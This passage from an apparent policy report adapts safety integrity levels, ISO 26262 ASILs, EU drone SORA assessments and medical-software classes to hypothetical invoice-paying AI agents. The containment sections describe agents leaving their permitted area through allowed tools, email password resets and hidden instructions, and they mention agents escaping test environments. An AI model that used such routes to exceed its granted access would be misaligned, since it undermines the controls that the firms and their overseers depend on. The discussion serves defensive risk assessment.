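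The regulators and Interface address partly different questions, since the regulators are concerned with whether a business complies with the law, and Interface with who should finally bear the cost of an injury. Suppose C deletes orders on a supplier's website. The supplier could claim from the firm that deployed C, and the firm could then try to recover the money from the developer if a software fault caused the deletion. This would resemble the insurance arrangement for cars and would not require anyone to agree on C's level first.

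For business agents, the regulators' approach seems the better starting point, because the firm chooses the agent's logins, limits and approval settings. Interface's argument is stronger for a consumer whose personal agent offers few settings and little explanation. That consumer has about as much control as a passenger in a self-driving car, and much less assurance that anyone has tested the agent.

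## Safety integrity levels from industrial machines and cars

Engineers of industrial machines and cars use safety integrity levels to rank how dependable a protective function has to be. These levels address how often a system may fail, which SAE levels leave out. The two main schemes are IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles.

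Neither scheme fits an invoice agent unchanged. ISO 26262 counts only bodily injury as harm, and a firm would struggle to prove a low failure rate for an agent whose model and surroundings keep changing. But two ideas carry over to agents quite well. Both schemes start with a hazard analysis, which needs no failure rate, and IEC 61508 rates the safeguards around a machine separately from the machine.

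### Four levels for a safety function

A safety function detects a dangerous situation and acts to make it safe. In a chemical plant, for example, a sensor, a controller and a valve might shut off the flow when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Under IEC 61508, engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The level applies to that function, not to the whole system, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university course text.

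The target depends on how often the plant needs the function.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In Lundteigen's example, a function at SIL 2 fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function reduces accidents from one a year to one in 200 years. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

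A SIL also determines how strict the rules are for hardware, software, tools and working procedures, because the probabilities mainly cover random failures, such as a worn valve. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes, and engineers control them through careful development. An agent's errors don't fit neatly into either category, because no part has worn out, yet the agent may pay a bill correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

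For invoice agent B, the obvious safety function is the check in the payment software that blocks any unapproved payment above 500 euros. The firm could require a SIL for this check without measuring the agent, since the check is ordinary code that compares two numbers.

But the check doesn't stop a wrong payment of 400 euros. The agent's judgement is the only protection against that, so the firm would have to rate the agent as a function in continuous use. If B paid ten bills an hour, even the upper limit of SIL 1, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would allow only one wrong payment in a million.

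### How ISO 26262 combines three ratings

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. Below ASIL A is "QM" (quality management), for which the standard requires no special safety measures. The scheme applies only to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reproduces them in a study of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane.

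| Factor | What engineers ask | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | S0: no injuries; S1: light or moderate; S2: severe, survival probable; S3: survival uncertain, or fatal |
| Exposure | How likely is the car to be in a situation where this failure would be dangerous? | E0: incredible; E1: very low; E2: low; E3: medium; E4: high |
| Controllability | Could the people involved avoid the harm by reacting in time? | C0: in general; C1: simply; C2: normally; C3: with difficulty or not at all |

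They then look up the level in a table of 36 combinations. Adding the three class numbers always gives the same level: a total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. The table has no entries for S0, E0 or C0, so a hazard that injures nobody gets no ASIL, whatever its other ratings.

In one of NHTSA's examples, a car with Level 3 automation steers out of its lane at medium speed on an undivided highway and hits an oncoming vehicle. The crash could be fatal (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions (E4), and the driver may not be ready to intervene (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If a driver could easily correct the steering (C1), the total would be 8 and the hazard ASIL B.

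Engineers use the level that results from the three ratings to decide how much work to put into preventing a steering failure. None of the ratings is the probability of that failure.

Human supervision can therefore lower a car's level, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines it doesn't affect whether an AI system is high-risk. But because drivers reportedly misuse Level 2 systems, NHTSA rated them twice, once for designs that keep the driver engaged and once for designs that don't. Four of the five hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D when the driver might not be paying attention, and the fifth was ASIL D either way. Similarly, invoice agent A's reviewer should count in its favour only if the product does something to keep that person reading the drafts.

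### A wrong payment by invoice agent B

Taken literally, ISO 26262 provides no level for a wrong payment by B. The agent isn't part of a road vehicle, and the standard defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", according to *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of its terms. If B pays 499 euros to a fraudster, nobody is hurt, so the severity is S0. If agent C emptied the firm's account, the severity would also be S0.

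IEC 61508 is a little broader. *What Systems Does IEC 61508 Cover?*, from the industrial equipment maker Omron, reproduces IEC text that allows engineers to use the standard to protect equipment or products where a failure would have serious economic consequences. A bank balance is neither equipment nor a product, but this use shows that the method doesn't require a risk of injury.

The next table replaces injury with money lost by a small firm. This scale is adapted for the example and is not part of ISO 26262. S1 covers losses of up to 2,000 euros, S2 losses of up to 100,000 euros, and S3 anything larger, which might force the firm to close. Exposure is E4 throughout because the firm pays bills every day. Controllability depends on whether someone could stop the loss in time.

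| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A drafts a very large wrong payment, and the reviewer reads drafts carefully | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Agent A does the same, and the reviewer approves everything | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Agent B makes one wrong payment of up to 500 euros | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Agent B repeats an error on 100 bills of 499 euros | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
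| Agent C empties a large account | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its worst result, so wrong payments by B would be ASIL C. Engineers rate a hazard before they add safeguards, so a daily ceiling of 2,000 euros, like the one in B's operational design domain, would not lower that level, even though it would reduce the severity of the loss to S1. The ceiling itself would have to be dependable enough for ASIL C.

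Under that rule, the table is right about B only if the 500-euro limit is part of B itself. If the limit is a safeguard added to an agent that could otherwise pay any amount, then without the safeguard B would be as dangerous as C, and the limit has to meet ASIL D. An integrity level therefore indicates how good the protection must be, not how safe the protected agent is. A regulator who read the letters as risk tiers could treat a well-guarded agent and an unguarded one alike.

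The money scale also depends on who sets it. A richer firm might extend S1 to 50,000 euros, which would move B's repeated error to ASIL B. The screening agent loses the firm no money directly, so it would still be at S0. Counting lost jobs would take a separate scale, and somebody would have to decide how many euros a lost job is worth. ISO 26262 avoids such comparisons by counting only injuries.

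### How many clean trials a target needs

Suppose the firm wants evidence that B pays wrongly less than once in 10,000 bills. It gives B a series of *n* test bills and finds no errors. If the chance of an error on each bill is *p*, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of a clean series is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The firm can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p* if an agent with that error rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean series. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

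*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For one error in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 bills, or about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6 and the firm needs about 46,000 bills. An annex to IEC 61508 uses the same factors, 3 and 4.6, for software with a record of past use. If one error occurs, the firm needs about 47,000 bills in total, with no second error, to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

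For a function needed less than once a year, the firm would need about 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it meets the upper failure limits for SILs 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. These trials alone would not be enough to claim a SIL, because the design rules would still apply. For the continuous version of SIL 1, at ten bills an hour, the firm would need about three million bills without a failure.

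A firm that pays 50 bills a day would take 600 working days to reach 30,000. It could test software faster than a machine by running many copies of B on test bills over a weekend. If the firm wrote the test bills itself, it would also know the right answers in advance. It is harder to know how well success on those bills predicts B's performance on the ones it will receive next year.

### Why a clean record can stop counting

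The calculation treats the trials as a Bernoulli process. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the probability of failure in such a process stays constant throughout the product's service life. When a provider replaces the model inside B, that probability may rise or fall. The 30,000 clean bills are then evidence about the old agent, and the firm has to start again or argue that the new one is no worse. A change to an interface can have the same effect, especially for C, which depends on other people's websites.

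The trials may not be independent either. If 30,000 bills come from 200 suppliers and B tends to repeat a misreading on every bill from the same supplier, the evidence may be closer to 200 trials than to 30,000. By the same rule, 200 error-free trials support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.5%.

Deliberate attack is a worse problem, because an attacker doesn't choose bills at random. B might pay every ordinary bill correctly but also pay a particular forgery every time, and a criminal who finds that forgery can send it again. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, note that filters built on AI models can catch more attacks, but a persistent attacker may need only one success.

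Classical reliability engineering needs a definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that agents based on language models currently have none of these. For example, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and may encounter websites and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

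This objection is much stronger for C than for B. The firm can define B's failures as paying the wrong account, paying the wrong amount or paying the same bill twice, and its past bills are a fair sample of the work. Rabanser and colleagues see the gap as a reason to develop proper definitions for agents and to start measuring in the meantime.

### What reliability tests have found

Their study, from Princeton University, has 12 measures in four groups:

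- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords a request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are.

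The measure of consistent results differs from accuracy. For each task, it is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five of five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A firm can plan for an agent's failures if they always occur on the same bills, but not if they occur on different bills each day.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked through 165 general tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they had known errors. They ran each task five times, and also tested the models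 with reworded tasks, altered data formats and simulated tool failures.

Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. All the models remained inconsistent from run to run, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates.

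The airline results are the most relevant to invoice agents. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless successes.

The tests are too small to support an integrity level. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so even a perfect record would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. The researchers also used only one set of scaffolding for each benchmark, had a language model judge the safety violations, and did not test deliberate attacks. Models released since mid-2026 may well do better.

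Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure while models still make mistakes, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Some would object that this measure will become unnecessary as models improve, and the researchers accept that a model that never makes a mistake is also perfectly consistent. They also want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, as with A, but unacceptable if it acts alone, as C does.

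### Hazard analysis of tool calls

Engineers can look for dangerous actions without knowing how often they will happen. One method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to avoid and lists the commands that a controller can give. For each command, analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, or give it too early, too late, too strongly or too weakly. In its lane-centring study, NHTSA applied this method to six commands and found 48 ways in which these commands could be unsafe.

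The table applies similar questions to B's payment call. The rules are examples of what the firm might put in the payment software.

| Way the call could go wrong | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| B does not pay when it should | A genuine bill goes unpaid, and the supplier stops deliveries | Alert the accountant two days before a bill is due |
| B pays when it should not | B pays a forged bill | Block payments to bank details that are not on file |
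| The amount is wrong | B reads 49.90 euros as 499 | Block payments that differ from the order |
| B pays too early | The goods have not arrived | Require a delivery record |
| B pays twice | B restarts before recording a payment | Reject a bill number that the firm has already paid |

Doshi and colleagues take this approach to agents that call several tools. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and gives the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The combination of calls reveals private medical information, even though no tool has malfunctioned and there is no attacker.

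To prevent this, the developer first lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes. The developer then works out which losses would damage those values and which actions could cause them. From this come precise rules on what data may go where and in what order the agent may call tools. Software outside the agent enforces the rules in four ways:

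- It blocks unacceptable actions, such as sending private details to a colleague.
- It requires certain actions, such as notifying each participant after moving a meeting.
- It allows safe actions without asking.
- It asks the user to confirm uncertain or high-stakes actions.

These risk tiers apply to sequences of actions, so they can catch dangers that scoring each tool call separately would miss. The user also gets fewer approval requests, because the software asks only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

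Doshi and colleagues checked the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences that break a rule. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none within the limits of the search once the rules were in place. The rules still let the agent move the meeting and tell people about it. This is stronger evidence than a series of trials without failures, but it concerns a simplified model of the agent and its tools. It also assumes that the labels on tools and data are right, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

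A hazard analysis covers only the hazards that the analysts list. NHTSA says that its list of malfunctions, compiled with a related method, is not exhaustive and depends on the analysts' judgement. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Hazard analysis therefore suits B better than C.

### Building assurance in layers

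The firm needs 30,000 clean trials only if the agent must meet the whole target alone. IEC includes layer of protection analysis among its methods for setting SILs, and the same reasoning can help with agents. If B pays wrongly once in 100 bills, and a separate check misses one in 100 of those errors, about one bill in 10,000 goes wrong. The firm could support each figure with about 300 clean trials, or 600 in all. It would then have 95% confidence in each figure and somewhat less in the combination.

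This works only if the check catches B's mistakes as well as it catches the test errors. A second language model might misread the same confusing bill, which ISO would call a common cause failure. A simple comparison with the bank details on file is less likely to share B's weaknesses. ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers assign lower ASILs to two redundant parts, provided the parts are sufficiently independent.

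Layers can also guard against different dangers. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose one check on the agent's plan, another on its surroundings and a third on its actions as it carries them out. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The plan is acceptable, but one room turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, so the second check blocks that visit. A check on the plan alone could not have caught this, because the information wasn't available yet.

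The probabilities combine differently here because all three checks have to hold. If the plan check holds with a probability of 99.9%, and each later check holds with the same probability once the earlier ones have, the whole system is safe with a probability of about 99.7%. Adding a check of this kind covers another danger but does not make up for a weak check. The third check, which Bensalem and colleagues designed largely for physical movement, would also be less useful in an invoice agent. They list as open two problems that also undermine the 30,000 trials: how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent, and what to do when conditions drift after deployment.

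Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, found a lack of safety guarantees under changing conditions and attack in all four fields they surveyed, from power systems to communication networks. They want a shared framework that resembles the graded certification of aircraft and cars. For payments, a bank or software vendor could start much smaller by certifying only the spending limit and the check on bank details, which are ordinary code with a fixed job, and assigning no safety integrity level to the agent they constrain.

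## Drone categories: tiers set by where the machine operates

The EU's drone rules assign a tier to each planned flight instead of to each model of drone. The tier depends largely on who is below and what else is in the air, so the same drone may need no permission to fly over a field but extensive safety evidence to fly over a town.

For riskier flights, operators can use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). It combines the danger to people on the ground with the danger to other aircraft, and gives credit for limits that the operator can support with evidence. It also covers where the drone could end up if the operator lost control of it. An assessor could adapt these questions to an AI agent with a bank login.

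### Three categories of flight

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets out three categories. The table gives the main conditions for each.

| Category | What puts a flight there | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays in the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, keeps a safe distance from people, carries no dangerous goods and drops nothing | No permission for the flight |
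| Specific | The flight fails any one of the open category's conditions | An authorisation based on a risk assessment, or a declaration for certain standard flights |
| Certified | The drone carries people or very dangerous goods, or is a certified type flying over a crowd, or the authority decides that nothing short of certification would make the flight safe enough | Certification of the drone and the operator and, where applicable, a pilot's licence |

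A 2 kg camera drone filming a farm within its pilot's sight is in the open category. If the pilot flies it behind trees where nobody can see it, the flight moves to the specific category.

An unusual flight therefore moves up a tier by default, whereas the EU's AI Act puts an unlisted use of AI in the lowest tier. An AI law modelled on the drone rules would put an agent in the lowest tier only if it met all of that tier's conditions.

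### How SORA reaches an assurance level

JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA for the specific category. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. That was still the latest version according to the June 2026 edition of EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which is comparable to crewed aviation, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

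The operator first looks up a ground risk class, using the drone's size and top speed and the most crowded part of the area it might fly over or fall on. The full table covers drones up to 40 metres across. These are its first three columns:

| People per square km | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except those involved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
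| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

From the second row to the sixth, each row allows ten times as many people as the one before and adds one point. The operator can subtract points for safeguards, and each point subtracted generally represents a 90% cut in risk. Safeguards include buildings that shelter people, limits on when and where the drone flies, observers who watch the ground, and parachutes that soften an impact.

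The credit depends on a safeguard's robustness, which is the lower of two ratings: how much it reduces the risk, and how good the evidence for it is (its assurance). An excellent parachute with weak evidence has low robustness and gets no credit. Low assurance only requires the operator to declare that the safeguard works, while high assurance requires the authority or a body it designates to verify it.

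The operator next determines the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (busy airspace). Keeping the drone in the pilot's sight lowers this class by one step, though never to a. The operator then combines the two classes to find the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Using EASA's published grid for this amounts to finding a level for each class and taking the higher one.

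| Level | Ground risk class after safeguards | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

A ground class above 7 puts the flight outside SORA, and the operator has to change the plan or consider the certified category.

The level determines how much the operator must prove about 17 safety objectives in areas such as crew training, maintenance and emergency procedures. The operator has to show low robustness on eight of them at level I and high robustness on all 17 at level VI. Up to level III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. At level IV, EASA has to verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, a formal approval of its whole design.

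For a SAIL, the operator supplies evidence about the people, procedures and design that experts judge sufficient to keep the drone under control. The operator does not have to demonstrate a number in trials, which a safety integrity level for a machine would require. SORA has no separate score for autonomy. A pilot or observer who watches the flight can earn credit, but EASA accepts that some highly automated drones may fly without anyone being able to intervene.

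### One delivery flight

EASA's guidance includes a partial example of a level III flight by a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second. The steps below show one way it could reach that level if the drone delivers parcels, out of its pilot's sight, over a suburb with up to 3,000 people per square kilometre.

1. The drone belongs in the 3-metre column and the row for under 5,000 people, so its ground risk class is 6.
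2. Most people are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof, which takes off one point and leaves 5.
3. A parachute of medium robustness takes off another, which leaves 4.
4. The authority's map puts the airspace in class b.
5. Ground class 4 gives level III and air class b gives level II, so the flight is at level III.

Without the parachute, the flight would be at level IV, and EASA would have to verify the drone's design. In Class C airspace, it would be at level IV with or without the parachute.

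The operator must also consider containment, which means keeping the drone out of the area around its planned route. This adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. Here the top speed is 30 metres per second, so the distance is 5,400 metres. In EASA's example, that area averages 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre and there are no large crowds nearby, so low containment is enough. An outdoor concert for 60,000 people within a kilometre of the route would raise the requirement to medium.

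Flights at higher levels often need less containment, because the operator has already done more to keep the drone from escaping. A level II flight by the same drone near that concert would need high containment.

### Translating the steps to software

The translation below is an illustration and not part of SORA.

| In SORA | For a software agent |
|---|---|
| Planned flight area | The systems, accounts and records the agent needs for its job |
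| Size and speed of the drone | How much one action can change, and how fast the agent can repeat it |
| People below | Accounts and records within reach |
| Shelter, restrictions, observers, parachutes | Backups, spending ceilings, a person watching, payments that the firm can recall |
| Other aircraft | People and programs that change the same records |
| Avoiding other aircraft in flight | Locking a record, or checking it again just before changing it |
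| Containment | Narrow logins and blocked network addresses |
| Safety objectives | Testing, training and procedures in proportion to the level |

Other users matter because two users' actions on the same record can conflict. Invoice agent B might read a bill as unpaid at 10:00, the accountant might pay it at 10:01, and B might pay it again at 10:02. Neither payment is a mistake on its own. None of the schemes in the earlier sections has a separate factor for such conflicts.

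Suppose the assessor measures ground risk by how many euros an agent could wrongly send in one round of bills. Class 4 covers up to 100,000 euros, and each class has a limit ten times that of the class below. The firm has 200 suppliers and 800,000 euros in the bank.

| Step | Invoice agent B | Invoice agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Planned area | Email, orders and payments to 200 known suppliers | Any page its browser can open |
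| Within reach | 200 × 500 euros = 100,000 euros, class 4 | At least 800,000 euros, class 5 |
| Safeguards | Daily ceiling of 2,000 euros, minus one point | None |
| Other users | One accountant, class b | Several employees with the same logins, class c |
| Level | II | At least IV |
| Containment | Three fixed calls and no other logins | None |

B's ceiling cuts the possible daily loss by 98%, which is enough for one point, but two would require 99%. If the firm merely declared that it had a ceiling, B would get no credit and would be at level III, because SORA gives no credit for operating restrictions of low robustness.

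SORA uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to fly, even if the operator plans to fly slowly, because a drone that is out of control may not keep to the plan. By the same reasoning, an assessor should rate B by what its login allows and ignore its instructions. If the 500-euro limit exists only in the instructions, B can reach the whole bank balance and starts in class 5, like C.

Invoice agent A can send nothing, so it would be at level I as long as no other user's work got in its way.

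### Containment for agents B and C

C's owner has trouble with the first step, describing the planned area. If the area is "any page", the assessor has to base the assessment on the most valuable thing C could reach, and nobody can estimate its value. If the owner names only the bank and three suppliers' websites, the rest of the web becomes the adjacent area, and nothing keeps C out of it. In SORA, an operator whose containment is too weak has to move the flight, improve the containment or accept a higher level. C's owner would have to do something similar, such as blocking all other addresses and giving C its own login with a payment limit.

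Email makes C's adjacent area particularly large. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read the firm's inbox and open links may be able to get into services nobody gave it a login for. B can read the same emails but has no tool for opening the link.

The three-minute rule also translates quite well to software, where the relevant time is how long the firm needs to notice a problem and cancel the agent's logins. If that takes until the next morning, the adjacent area includes everything the agent could reach overnight.

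SORA's assumption that an escaped drone flies off in a random direction is wrong for agents, though. EASA uses the average population of the adjacent area on that basis, but an attacker who controls an agent through a hidden instruction will send it towards the most valuable account. The assessor should therefore use the worst case outside the planned area as well as inside it.

Containment also has to work in practice. An agent can leave its planned area through a permitted tool, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that sent messages through calendar invitations. In 2026, several agents left the test environments meant to contain them. A firm would itself need to try to get out of B's permitted area before claiming more than low robustness.

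### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

SORA suits agents mainly because it classifies an operation. Two firms could buy the same agent and get different levels, depending on which logins they gave it and which limits they could prove. An authorisation also has definite boundaries, because the European Commission's regulation requires it to specify the locations, operating limits and safeguards. An equivalent document for B would be much like its operational design domain, but with an authority's approval.

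The rules also account for who bears the risk. SORA's targets protect people not involved in the flight, and the regulation requires the operator to consider how far those affected can assess and control the danger. Singapore's list omits this factor.

However, SORA depends on maps. EASA expects national authorities to designate population maps, but these can be wrong. Census maps often show shops and factories as unpopulated because nobody lives there, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), so an authority may raise the figures for those areas. A firm can map its own accounts and records in a similar way, but it will probably make similar mistakes, such as missing a salary spreadsheet in a folder of old invoices. It also cannot map what is behind another company's website.

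Airspace also has an authority that can refuse a flight. Inside a firm, the IT department could play this role, and for payments the bank could, if it knew an agent was using the account. But no single body can approve everything C might do on other people's websites, and the owners of those sites often can't tell that C is an agent.

Drone regulators are making drones easier to identify. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026) reports that in September EASA proposed lowering the weight above which a drone's operator must register from 250 grams to 100 grams, and requiring drones above the new threshold to broadcast their identity. Authorities would also verify operators' identities.

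Another obstacle is that SORA counts only deaths, partly because authorities can count them reliably, and leaves out privacy, security and financial loss. EASA judged JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements disproportionate and removed them from the European version, although it recommends checking for vulnerabilities above level III. A risk assessment for an agent that reads strangers' emails would have to make security central.

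The screening agent hardly fits. SORA addresses what happens after an operator loses control, but this agent could rank applicants unfairly without ever leaving its permitted files.

Running many copies of an agent would also need extra rules. EASA recommends looking for shared faults when several drones fly together, as in a light show, but SORA does not yet cover collisions between drones. If the firm ran ten copies of B, each with its own 2,000-euro ceiling, the same misreading in every copy could cost 20,000 euros a day, so the ceiling would have to apply to all the copies together.

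The 17 safety objectives are harder to adapt to AI agents. They come from long experience of what keeps drones safe, and nobody has comparable experience with agents. A regulator could quickly copy the six levels, but would have much less basis for deciding what a level III agent should have to prove.

### The cost of approval

Assessing every operation separately is slow. A Catalan drone operator announced Spain's first level III authorisation in July 2026 after nearly a year of work, according to sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026). The trade site Unmanned Airspace published a complaint that even repetitive, low-risk flights in towns at levels I and II need lengthy approvals. Firms change their agents' settings far more often than drone operators change their routes, so a similar process for agents would soon fail to keep up.

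EASA assesses some of the most common kinds of drone flight in advance and publishes a list of what the operator has to do, so the operator doesn't have to do a full assessment. A bank could do the same for agents that pay only known suppliers, up to 500 euros per payment and 2,000 euros a day. B's owner could then show that the payment software enforces those limits, and would need a new assessment only to exceed them.

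## Medical software: a scheme for physical devices extended to programs

Medical device regulators have already extended risk tiers from physical devices to programs that run on ordinary computers. They assign tiers based on how ill the patient is and what people use the program's output for. This works fairly well for software that advises a doctor, but it barely distinguishes an agent that places an order from software that only recommends one.

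### The IMDRF matrix

Traditional device classes depend largely on physical facts, such as how far a device goes into the body and how long it stays there. These facts are little help in classifying a program on a doctor's phone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a different basis in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). Its framework covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, whatever technology the software uses.

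The first factor is the patient's situation. It is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, and serious if mistakes could have lasting consequences but there is usually time to notice them. Other situations are non-serious. The second factor is what the software's output is for:

- **Treating or diagnosing:** the output leads to immediate or near-term action.
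- **Driving clinical management:** it guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease.
- **Informing clinical management:** it gives options or background and triggers no near-term action.

Together, the two factors give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
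| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The two factors count equally. If each is scored from 1 to 3, a total of 6 is category IV, 5 is III, 4 is II and anything lower is I.

IMDRF's examples include two programs that examine skin lesions. One works out whether a lesion is malignant, which puts it in category IV. The other tracks a lesion's growth to supplement what a doctor already knows, so it is in category III.

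IMDRF lists many other factors that affect patient safety, including how much users rely on the output and whether they can spot an error. It doesn't use them to set the category because they can't be determined from a manufacturer's statement of intended use. Software intended for several situations gets the highest category that applies, and a change to its stated use calls for a new assessment.

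IMDRF's examples don't always follow its definitions. It says a serious situation should count as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. Yet it treats a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients as a serious situation and puts it in category II. If a patient uses the program without that support, it should be in category III.

### Rule 11 in EU law

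Unlike the IMDRF framework, the EU's Rule 11 is binding law. It appears in Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer's intended purpose determines which of the regulation's four classes a device falls into: I (low risk), IIa, IIb or III (high risk).

| Purpose of the software | Class |
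|---|---|
| Providing information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

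Rule 11 classifies software by how bad the result of a decision could be, but not by how much the software contributes to the decision. A program that lists treatment options for a minor complaint is in IMDRF's category I, but Rule 11 puts it in class IIa. The higher class is more expensive for manufacturers, who can certify class I software themselves but need a notified body, an independent assessor, for anything above it.

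The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says Rule 11 has put most medical software in class IIa, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, says many products ended up in a higher class than expected. These are lawyers' impressions rather than counts of products, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

The shortage of assessors is better documented. Very few notified bodies were in place when the regulation took effect in May 2021, which created bottlenecks, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). By December 2025 there were 51, in a sector with more than 38,000 companies. To avoid device shortages, the EU had to extend the transition period for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

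Rule 11 was only one cause of the queue. The regulation also required stronger clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper, adds that notified bodies may interpret the law differently from manufacturers and from one another. A regulator that moved most office agents up a tier could create a similar queue.

### The proposed new Rule 11

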